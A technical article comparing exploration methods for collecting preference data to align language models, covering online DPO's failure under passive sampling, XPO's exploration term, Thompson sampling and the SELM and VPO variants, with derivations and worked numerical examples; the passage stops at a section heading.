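# Exploration methods for collecting preference data to align language models: exploratory preference optimisation, active preference learning and how they compare

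## How preference data are collected, and what exploration adds

Preference tuning comes late in training, after a language model has learned to write from large amounts of text. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that response more probable and the other less so. The technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and developers use it for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that are hard to write down as rules.

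Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human comparison costs roughly a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. A hundred thousand comparisons would therefore cost roughly $100,000 or more from people and under $1,000 from a model. Human comparisons are still useful despite their price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a language model's labels are consistent but have biases that the model trained on them absorbs.

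The *preference oracle* is whatever judges which response is better. It can be a person, a language model or a reward model (a network that gives each response a score). The *label budget* is the number of comparisons the project can afford to have judged. Exploration methods try to train a better model with the same budget by influencing which responses the oracle compares.

### From a label to a training signal

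A labelled comparison consists of a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response (the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work), but training usually uses only which response won. The winner only has to be better than the other response, and may still be incorrect or poor, so what a model can learn from a label depends heavily on which two responses were compared.

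To turn such bits into a quantity that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although groups of voters can easily produce them.

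In the older form of RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the labels, choosing the rewards that make the observed verdicts most probable. They then tune the language model by reinforcement learning on the KL-regularised objective:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the *reference model*, the one from which preference training starts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It keeps the trained model near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference model. A known formula gives the exact solution:

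π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by β matters for exploration because, when β is small, the best policy may favour responses that the reference model almost never produces. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability by e^10, about 22,000, relative to other responses. A response that the reference model writes once in 22,000 attempts can therefore become about as probable as a common response worth one unit less.

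Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π_best then yields the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which training averages over all labelled pairs:

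loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The quantity β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] serves as the reward and is called the *implicit reward*. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the probability of response A from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowered that of response B from 0.03 to 0.01. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 for A and 0.1 × ln(1/3) ≈ −0.11 for B. The gap of 0.18 corresponds to a predicted probability of 54% that A wins. Before training, every implicit reward is zero and every prediction is 50%.

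If the oracle now prefers A, the DPO update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight proportional to the chance the model had given to B being preferred, here 46%. Had the model already given A a 99% chance of being preferred, the weight would have been 1%, and the label would have barely changed the model while costing the same.

### Offline, iterative and online collection

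DPO began as an *offline* method, in which the reference model generates pairs of responses, people label them, and training runs on the finished dataset. Teams often reuse a public dataset of other models' responses instead. In both cases the data stay fixed while the model changes, so the labels increasingly concern text the model would no longer write.

*Iterative* collection repeats the cycle a few times. The current model writes a large batch of responses, the oracle labels them, and the next model trains on the result. Human labelling tends to follow this pattern for practical reasons. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels weekly over about six weeks, and notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

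In fully *online* collection, the model changes after every small step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues sampled two responses from the current model at each training iteration, had a language model pick the winner, and updated the current model on the result. With DPO's loss, this method is called online DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a general form of the loop that also works with the losses of two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Few human workforces could label responses fast enough for such a loop, which is one reason to use models as oracles in research on it.

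Researchers still disagree about how much fresh data matter. Lambert reports that work around Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, found it important that some of the compared responses come from the model in training. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, instead used preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

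Offline, iterative and online DPO all use ordinary samples from a model, so the oracle mostly compares responses that are already probable under that model. This is *passive sampling*, which has no mechanism for seeking out informative comparisons. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved that passive sampling can fail badly even when collection is fully online. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a tiny probability. With constant probability, online DPO runs for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds without producing a policy within 1/8 of the best value of the objective. That is about six rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

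This happens because a response that never appears never gets a label, and without a label nothing raises its probability. However, the example is a deliberately constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how often real reference models are this lopsided on responses that matter.

### The problem as a dueling bandit

Most of the theory treats preference collection as a *contextual dueling bandit*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In the dueling version, the learner never observes a payoff, only which of two options won. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. In each round, the learner receives a prompt (the context) and chooses two responses, the oracle picks the one it prefers, and the learner updates.

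The learner has to balance exploitation, which means choosing responses that already look good, with exploration, which means choosing responses whose comparison would improve later choices. *Regret* measures how much reward the learner loses by not always showing the best response. Liu and colleagues calculate the regret of one round as the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two responses shown. If the best response is worth 2 and the learner shows responses worth 1.5 and 0.5, the regret is 1. Total regret is the sum over all rounds. Definitions vary, so two regret bounds may apply to different quantities. For example, the Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* list a strong form that counts only the worse option in each pair and a weak form that counts only the better one.

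Low regret is not always the right goal. Showing the best response twice would incur no regret, but the resulting label would be random. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish two situations. When a company collects comparisons from users of a live chatbot, regret matters because the users have to read both responses. A company that pays annotators can show them poor responses without harm, so it aims to get a good final model from as few labels as possible.

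That second quantity is the *sample complexity*, the number of labelled comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy. If a learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, its average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T. A policy picked at random from those rounds is then within ε of the best on average once T reaches the order of 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

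How hard exploration is depends on the problem, and *coverability* is a common way to express this. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for reinforcement learning in general. For a single prompt it comes down to:

C = minimum over μ of the maximum over π and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here μ is one fixed distribution from which to collect responses, and π ranges over every policy the learner could end up with. If C is 10, some data distribution produces each response at least a tenth as often as any of those policies would. With two possible responses, C is never more than 2, because choosing between them at random produces each one half the time. But if the reference model writes the better response only once in 22,000 attempts, its ratio against a policy that always writes that response is 22,000. Exploration is meant to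 close the gap between these two ratios. The learner does not know the ideal μ in advance, but the 2022 paper proved that an algorithm that explores deliberately still achieves regret of order √(C·T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the length of each episode, provided that its class of value estimates is rich enough.

The algorithm in that proof relies on *optimism*, which means acting on the most favourable view of the rewards that the data still allow. The learner then either collects a high reward or gets a disappointing result that rules that view out. The textbook version adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to each option's average reward, where t is the current round and N is the number of times the learner has tried that option. A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so counting is of little use, and methods for language models need another way to tell which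 responses are unfamiliar.

One sign that a new label would be informative is disagreement within a *reward ensemble*, which is a set of reward models, or of output heads on one model, that learn from the same labels but start from different weights. If four members all give A a 50% chance of beating B, they all rate the responses as about equally good, and another label would change little. If they give 10%, 90%, 20% and 80%, the average is still 50%, but the existing labels have not settled which response is better, and a new one could. A single reward model's estimate of 50% would not distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues train small heads on top of a frozen language model and tie each head to its own initial weights to keep the heads from all converging on the same answer. The measure is imperfect because heads that share the same frozen features can also make the same mistake.

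Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores through randomness and needs no exploration bonus, which makes it a natural baseline for newer methods. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, draws one, and picks the response that scores highest under it. When labels are scarce, the draws vary widely and so do the chosen responses, but both vary less as labels accumulate. Because a comparison needs two responses, the two-draw form draws another reward function to choose the second, and redraws if it gets the same response again. Liu and colleagues use this form for live services. For paid labelling, they choose the first response the same way, then choose the second so that the predicted result of the comparison varies most across plausible reward functions. Computing the exact distribution for large networks and searching all possible responses are both infeasible,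 so in practice they pick a random ensemble member and the best of a set of sampled candidates. Stanford's slides equate online DPO with Thompson sampling, which is correct only if a draw from a distribution over reward functions selects the pair. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO instead samples both responses directly from the current model.

### Two places where exploration can enter

A method can build exploration into the training objective by adding an *exploration bonus* to a loss such as DPO's. The bonus pushes the model towards responses whose value is uncertain, so it samples them more often. XPO, the algorithm from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, works this way.

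Alternatively, a method can keep the loss unchanged and use a *selection rule* to choose which comparisons the oracle labels. The rule scores possible comparisons and sends only the most promising ones to the oracle, as active preference learning (APL) does for DPO. This is useful when generating a response is much cheaper than judging it, which is clearly true with human annotators but less clearly true when the oracle is an inexpensive model.

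A comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, so a selection rule can choose prompts, pairs of responses, or both. Choosing prompts allows it to skip those for which existing labels already settle which responses are better. Choosing pairs matters because eight candidate responses to one prompt form 28 possible pairs, some far more informative than others. To choose both, the rule can score every pair for every prompt and select the highest-scoring pairs overall, up to the labelling budget. Unlike choosing pairs within each prompt, choosing prompts changes the mix of topics on which the model trains, possibly away from what users ask about.

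Selection's main weakness is that it can only pick from responses some model has already written. If a response has a chance of one in 22,000 and the model writes 20 candidates per prompt, that response appears for about one prompt in 1,100, and no scoring rule can select it for the others. Liu and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work that refined a reward model through careful selection but drew all its candidates from a fixed language model or even a fixed dataset. An exploration bonus addresses the problem directly by changing the probabilities of the responses. However, it also pulls the model away from the best fit to the labels, so its strength has to be tuned, and on its own it does not keep uninformative pairs from reaching the oracle. The approaches can also overlap. SEA, the Thompson sampling system that Liu and colleagues built, uses a reward ensemble to select pairs.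 It also trains the language model on preference labels from individual ensemble members, so that its candidates include more of the responses that some member scores highly.

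## XPO: adding an exploration term to DPO

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) modifies online DPO by adding one term to the loss and drawing one of the two compared responses from the reference model. Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and MIT released it in May 2024. They designed it to fix the failure of passive sampling described in their Proposition 2.1, and the proof shows what an exploration term has to correct.

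### How online DPO gets stuck

The proof uses one prompt and two responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of ½, and the reference model generates A with the tiny probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). Online DPO first samples twice from this model and usually gets B both times. When B is compared with itself, the two implicit rewards cancel, so the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy and its gradient is zero. The model therefore doesn't change before the next round. Over 1/(2p) rounds, the chance that A never appears is at least one in four.

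Substituting for p gives the same bound as before, ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is 134,000 at β = 0.01 but only about 260 at β = 0.02. Developers use values this small. Li and Yan (2025) point out in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02.

Proposition 2.1 picks a new reference model for each β, and the smaller β is, the rarer the good response A is under that model. For any one reference model, A takes about 1/(2p) rounds to appear, whatever β is. Instead, β determines how rare a response can be and still be worth finding. Raising A's probability from p to nearly 1 incurs a KL penalty of about β · log(1/p). In this construction the penalty is always 1/8, against a reward gain of ½. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the one-in-268,000 response from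 the β = 0.01 example would be 1.25, so the best policy would keep that response rare.

The conference version of the paper adds a second construction, which shows that for any reference model, not just a specially chosen one, there is a reward function on which online DPO can fail. Xie and colleagues start from an arbitrary reference model and K possible responses, where K can be anything from 4 to exp(1/(8β)). The reference model must give some response a probability of at most 1/K. If that response has a reward of 1 and all the others 0, online DPO can fail for K/2 rounds. However, both constructions allow the learner only two candidate policies, the reference model and the optimum, so an algorithm that explores has a single alternative to test. If the candidates instead included K policies that each always write a different response, coverability would be K, and the guarantee for XPO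 would be correspondingly weaker.

Proposition 2.1 also covers only the wait for the first useful comparison. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse what plain online DPO does after that. They show that training on each sufficiently large batch makes the model's own samples more informative, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. To reach error ε, their version needs about C · ln(1/ε) labels in total, where C measures how well the sampled responses cover the target policy. Any offline learner needs about C/ε² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6C labels for their version and 10,000C for the offline learner.

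These results are compatible, because C can itself be exponentially large when the reference model rarely writes good responses, and every batch has to exceed it. But Kim and colleagues measure coverage through the features of responses, with rewards that are linear in those features. Labels on common responses can then reveal the reward of a rare one that shares their features, and C can be far smaller than the rarity of any single response would suggest. The two-response example rules this out by design. How badly passive sampling does in practice therefore depends on how much a language model generalises between responses, which neither proof settles. (Work on greedy sampling goes further still and proves logarithmic regret with no deliberate exploration.)

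### The algorithm

XPO starts with the reference model and an empty dataset. In each round i it does the following:

1. Draw a prompt xᵢ, sample one response yᵢ from the current model and another, ỹᵢ, from the reference model.
2. Ask the oracle which it prefers, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. Train the next model on every pair collected so far, by minimising

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ) + Σ (DPO loss on pair i)

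After T rounds, XPO has T + 1 models, counting the reference model, and returns the one that scores best on the KL-regularised objective. Developers can estimate that score on held-out data.

The number α sets the strength of exploration. At α = 0 the loss is the DPO loss, and XPO differs from online DPO only in drawing the second response from the reference model. The new term needs almost no extra computation, since the DPO loss already requires log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ). This is why Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to existing code.

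Minimising the new term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which raises the total probability of all other responses because probabilities sum to one. This shift alone can't explain why the method works, since nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish and the term doesn't steer probability away from them. The method works because of what the log-probabilities of the reference model's responses imply about reward.

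### Why lowering those probabilities is optimistic

In the derivation of DPO, the true reward equals the best policy's implicit reward plus β log Z(x), a term that cancels between two responses. XPO relies on that term. It is the *value* of the prompt, V(x), the highest score that any policy can reach on the KL-regularised objective for x, and it is the same for every response. Subtracting the implicit reward from the true one therefore gives the value that a candidate policy π implies:

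implied value = r(x, ỹ) − β log [π(ỹ|x) / π_ref(ỹ|x)]

For a given reference response ỹ, r and π_ref are fixed, so a lower log π(ỹ|x) implies a higher value. The extra term is therefore optimistic. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, it favours the one under which the best achievable outcome is highest.

Take β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. All labels so far compare B with itself. Set B's reward to 0 and consider two hypotheses about A:

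| Hypothesis | Best policy's chance of writing A | log π(B) | Implied value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth the same as B | 1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| A is worth 1 more than B | 99.6% | −5.41 | 0.54 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, so it doesn't favour moving online DPO away from the reference model. XPO's loss is lower by 5.4α, for every reference response in the sum, under the policy that nearly always writes A. XPO therefore switches to that policy, and the next round almost certainly compares A with B.

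If A is worth 1 more, it wins 73% of these comparisons and the labels support the switch. If A and B are equally good, A wins only half the time. Each comparison then adds about 0.12 on average to the DPO loss of the A-writing policy, relative to the reference model, while the exploration term subtracts 5.4α from the total objective. The labels can correct the mistake only if α is below about 0.022. With a larger α, the model would keep writing A regardless of the evidence.

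The example also shows why XPO samples the second response from the reference model. If both responses came from the current model, the optimistic policy would produce A twice in 99% of rounds, and those rounds would give no information about whether A beats B. Xie and colleagues report that sampling both from the current model can make exploration fail when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses well.

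### DPO as an approximation of Q*

So far we have treated a response as a single choice, but a language model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning theory uses a function called Q* to evaluate each choice in a sequence. For language, Q* takes the text so far and a possible next token, and gives the best score achievable after adding that token, counting both the reward and the KL penalty.

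Suppose a policy derives from some estimate f of these values. Xie and colleagues show that for every complete response:

β log [π_f(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V_f(x) + sum of Bellman errors

Here V_f(x) is the value of the prompt according to f. A *Bellman error* is the inconsistency in f at one token: the value f assigns to the token, minus the sum of the reward received there and the value f assigns to the resulting text. If f equals Q*, every Bellman error is zero and the equation reduces to the one behind DPO. Fitting DPO to labels pushes the left side towards the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, which drives the sum of the errors towards zero. DPO therefore learns an approximation of Q* without representing it separately, which Xie and colleagues call *implicit Q\*-approximation*.

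Older algorithms that combined optimism with flexible function classes had to solve constrained optimisation problems that are intractable in general, whereas XPO gets the same kind of optimism from a differentiable loss. This method requires the equation to hold for each individual response, which it does because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. The equation doesn't hold in this way when outcomes are random, so the theory wouldn't cover, for instance, a model whose tools return unpredictable results halfway through a response.

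### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model and that total rewards lie between 0 and R_max. It has three further conditions:

- Realisability: the class Π of policies that training can reach contains the best policy for the KL-regularised objective.
- Bounded density ratios: for every policy in Π and every response, log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β.
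- Coverability: the coefficient C, defined over whole responses, is small enough for the bound to be useful. Any value is allowed, but more labels are needed as C grows.

With a suitable α, the policy that XPO returns then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor:

shortfall ≤ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2·R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T )

To come within ε of the best policy, XPO therefore needs a number of labels proportional to C · log|Π| / ε², ignoring other factors. This bound has no exp(1/β) factor. In the two-response example, C is at most 2 for every β, so XPO avoids the exponential wait. Earlier guarantees for passive online methods depended on the largest ratio between a policy in the class and the reference model. The second condition allows that ratio to reach exp(V_max/β), which is about 485 million for V_max = 1 and β = 0.05. XPO's bound still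 has a factor exponential in the reward range, which the later method SE-POPO was designed to remove.

This bound is useful mainly for how it scales, and above all because it doesn't depend on how well the reference model covers good responses. It doesn't give a usable label budget for a real model. The stated version requires Π to be finite, and counting every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights makes log|Π| about 89 billion. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes and can give much smaller effective sizes. The prescribed α can't be computed directly because it depends on C and R_max, which developers don't know. It also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

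The theorem as stated assumes one model update per label. In the conference version, Xie and colleagues prove a variant with K labels per update. The total number of labels still grows as 1/ε², but the number of updates grows only as 1/ε. Other factors aside, reducing the error ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of updates by 10 instead of 100. Having fewer updates suits human labelling because the labels arrive in batches.

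### How the proof works

The proof starts from an exact identity. For a policy π, define the error of its implicit reward as g(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y), leaving out the prompt. Then for any distribution ν over responses:

J(π_best) − J(π) = β · E_ν[log π − log π_best] + E_π[g] − E_ν[g]

J is the KL-regularised objective and E_ν is an average over responses drawn from ν. The identity holds because E_π[g] is −J(π) and the log π terms cancel in the average over ν, leaving the average of r − β log [π_best/π_ref]. This quantity equals V, and therefore J(π_best), on every response.

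Now let ν be the reference model. The term with log π − log π_best is negative whenever π gives reference responses less log-probability, on average, than π_best does. XPO's exploration term pushes π in this direction. The difference E_π[g] − E_ν[g] measures how badly the implicit rewards predict the true reward gap between a response from π and one from ν. XPO collects labels on such pairs, and the DPO loss trains π to predict those labels well.

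This reasoning has a gap, because the policy in round t has learned from pairs that earlier policies produced, but it may write responses that they never wrote. Coverability closes this gap. A response counts as new until the earlier policies' probabilities of writing it add up to C times its probability under the ideal data distribution μ. The total probability that XPO assigns to new responses across all rounds is then at most 2C, however many rounds it runs. Once a response is no longer new, past prediction errors bound the current error, up to a factor of log T.

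The last step uses realisability, the assumption that the best policy is in the class. That policy has zero prediction error and no shortfall in optimism. XPO minimises an estimate of the two combined, so the policy it picks can't do much worse than that, apart from sampling noise. Raising α increases the term in the bound that comes from encountering new responses, while lowering it increases the term that comes from noise. Balancing the two terms gives the √(C · log|Π| / T) rate.

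### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 3.1 assumes that XPO finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round. The loss is non-convex, so gradient descent may not reach that minimum. Even with simple log-linear policies, the exploration term alone makes the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β approaches zero, and note that the loss becomes convex only when β is at least roughly as large as the reward range. However, XPO is supposed to help when β is small, because that is when passive sampling fails.

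The reference model can also be a poor source of responses to compare against. Li and Yan construct a case in which it nearly always writes a response worth 0, while two rare responses are worth R_max and R_max − 2. With R_max = 10, the better rare response beats the common one in 99.995% of comparisons and the other beats it in 99.97%, so telling the two apart this way would take thousands of labels. If they were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough. Li and Yan prove that always taking the second response from such a reference model can leave a persistent shortfall for up to e^(R_max)/2 rounds, about 11,000 here. The result is limited, since it guarantees only a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64. It is also consistent with Theorem 3.1, which already contains e^(2·R_max).

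Their remedy is to compare responses from consecutive versions of the model, so that the policy supplying the second response improves during training. XPO partly allows this, since its general form lets the second response come from any fixed policy or from some changing ones, such as a random mixture of all past models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that bonuses of this kind are averages over responses from some policy, and that a small set of past comparisons gives only a noisy estimate of where exploration is still needed. A few unlucky labels can then lead the model to stop producing a whole type of response. XPO's term indeed does not track which comparisons the oracle has already judged. It lowers the probability of all reference responses alike, and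 the method accounts for uncertainty only because the DPO loss counteracts this where labels exist.

Zhang and colleagues add an explicit record of past comparisons. They represent each pair by the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and give a larger bonus to pairs that differ in ways past comparisons haven't covered. If 99 past comparisons all had the same feature difference, of length 1, the bonus for another such pair would fall to about a tenth of its initial size (with the method's regularisation constant at 1). This resembles the textbook bonus that shrinks with the square root of a count, but it works even when no response ever repeats. The doubts about what XPO's term favours have also come up, in similar form, for SELM and VPO, closely related methods that other groups released in the same week as XPO.

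The Bradley-Terry assumption is harder to drop. If preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), no reward function describes them, and the implied value behind XPO's optimism no longer exists. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case, which the XPO paper had listed as future work, in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They look for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, once KL penalties are included. Standard iterative methods for finding such a policy have the same weakness as online DPO and can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

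XPO's exploration term doesn't carry over, so Nan and colleagues instead train a separate explorer policy to find opponents against which the current model has too few comparisons. They keep a likelihood term in the loss but reverse its sign, raising the probability of the model's own recent responses to keep updates stable. With equal compute, a simplified version of their method outperformed the baselines they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

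### The experiment

The 2024 preprint includes one experiment on a language model. Xie and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They reused an existing iterative DPO pipeline, including its prompts and its oracle, a preference model also based on Llama 3 8B. They ran three iterations with two responses per prompt, once with XPO's exploration term and once without. The table gives the results on two chat benchmarks, in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

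| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, iteration 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, iteration 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, iteration 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
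| Original pipeline's final model, eight responses per prompt | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO scores 2.0 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points. The table shows only one run of each method, so the chat results are consistent with no real difference between the two methods.

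On GSM8K, XPO's final model scores 3 points higher than iterative DPO's, which ends slightly below the starting model while XPO's ends above it. Results on the other academic benchmarks are mixed. XPO leads on all five benchmarks in the preprint's main comparison, which include GSM8K, but trails on all four in the appendix. Its average over the nine is 59.61, against 59.47 for iterative DPO.

The preprint also presents XPO as matching other DPO variants with much less data. The original pipeline generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst, while XPO used a quarter as many responses. XPO scores higher than that pipeline's final model on Arena-Hard but lower on AlpacaEval 2. Iterative DPO without an exploration term also beats that final model on Arena-Hard with the same number of responses as XPO, so exploration isn't needed for this reduction in data.

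The run also departed from the algorithm in the theorem in ways that limit what even a clear win could have shown:

- Both responses came from the current model, the arrangement that the same paper warns can defeat exploration at small β.
- β was 0.1. Proposition 2.1 applies only below about 0.087, and its formula would give fewer than two rounds at 0.1, so this wasn't a setting in which the theory predicts that passive sampling gets stuck.
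- α was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. Zero is reasonable at the end, when no more data will follow, but the earlier values are tiny. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes on a response's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, which is 5,000 times as strong.

The experiment shows that a very weak exploration term can be added to an ordinary DPO pipeline without damaging the model. It does not test whether XPO finds good responses that passive sampling would miss. A test of that would use a small β, a reference model known to produce the best responses only rarely, and several seeds.

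### The preprint and the ICLR version

Xie and colleagues presented the final version as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on 24 April 2025. This version has no experiments and describes its focus as "purely theoretical". It omits the preprint's experiment and the abstract's claim that XPO was more sample-efficient than DPO variants without exploration "in a preliminary evaluation". It also calls XPO the first *simple* algorithm of its kind with a proof of sample efficiency, instead of the first *practical* one, though it still describes the method as highly practical a few pages later.

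Xie and colleagues added two theoretical results, one for large batches and one on the failure of online DPO for an arbitrary reference model. They also corrected a constant in the proof of Proposition 2.1, changing the lower bound on the failure probability from 1/e to 1/4, and left Theorem 3.1 unchanged.

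## SELM, VPO and COPO: other exploration terms, and whether they favour new responses

SELM and VPO derive almost the same exploration term as XPO from a simpler starting point. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, they favour the one whose best response scores highest. COPO instead estimates how often each response has appeared in the data so far and rewards the model for writing uncommon ones. All three methods add one term to the DPO loss, and α sets the strength of that term.

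### SELM and VPO: two derivations of one term

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a separate reward model and adds α · max r(x, y) to the objective for fitting it, which is the simplest form of optimism.

Taken literally, this objective has a flaw. Adding 100 to every reward raises the maximum without changing any predicted preference, so the rewards need a fixed zero point. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses. VPO, which Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, requires rewards to average zero over a fixed "calibration" distribution of responses, π_cal. Both methods also include the KL penalty and then use DPO's formula to write the reward in terms of the policy. The results are two losses to minimise:

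SELM: DPO loss + αβ · average over y from π_ref of log π(y|x)

VPO: DPO loss + αβ · average over y from π_cal of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The log π_ref in VPO's term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the two losses are equivalent when π_cal is the reference model. Like XPO's term, both lower the probability of familiar responses. VPO also has an offline version, which reverses the sign and so raises the probability of the calibration responses. This is a cautious choice, because no new labels will arrive to correct optimism.

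In practice, unlike XPO, SELM makes the newest model the reference model after each round, so its exploration term lowers the probability of the model's own latest responses. SELM also reuses an existing preference dataset. For each prompt, the current model writes one new response, a ranking model ranks it against the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, and training uses the best and worst of the three.

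Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM explores selectively, whereas DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately. Their Theorem 5.1 shows that, for any policy π, the new term lowers the probability of responses from the policy that minimises implicit reward plus a KL penalty for departing from π. But that policy is proportional to π · exp(−log [π/π_ref]), which equals π_ref. The "low-reward" responses are therefore the reference model's ordinary responses, whichever π is chosen, and the theorem restates what the term does by construction. As with XPO, only the labels separate promising responses from gibberish.

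The term's average gradient is also zero at the start of each round, because the model and its reference are then identical and the average of log π over reference responses is at its maximum. The term mainly amplifies differences from the reference that the labels, or chance in sampling, have already caused.

### Guarantees that still depend on 1/β

Both methods have regret bounds that grow as √T, which sounds equivalent to XPO's guarantee. The other factors are less favourable.

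For policies that are log-linear in d features, SELM's bound is of order

e^R · √(d · T · log(|Π|/δ))

where R limits the size of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. XPO's corresponding condition limits β times that quantity. For a given reference model, the log ratio of the best policy grows roughly as 1/β, so SELM's factor can be exponential in 1/β. In the earlier two-response example, with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the largest log ratio is 5.4 and the factor is already about 220. The theorem also covers a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than the one the experiments used, and its proof follows Xie and colleagues.

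VPO's bound makes the dependence explicit. It assumes that rewards are linear in d known features and gives total regret of order

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ · d · T)

where C limits the size of the reward parameters and κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. With C = 1, the exponential is about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. Even with a single feature and β = 0.1, the average regret per round would not fall below 1 until about 26 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

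This factor arises in the proof because VPO samples both responses from the current model but measures rewards relative to the calibration distribution. The current model may generate calibration responses up to κ · exp(2C/β) times less often than that distribution does, so accuracy on the collected pairs guarantees correspondingly little accuracy on calibration responses. XPO avoids this problem by drawing its second response from the reference model. Because of this factor, VPO's theorem doesn't rule out the exponentially long wait that can occur with passive sampling at small β.

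### What SELM and VPO gained over DPO

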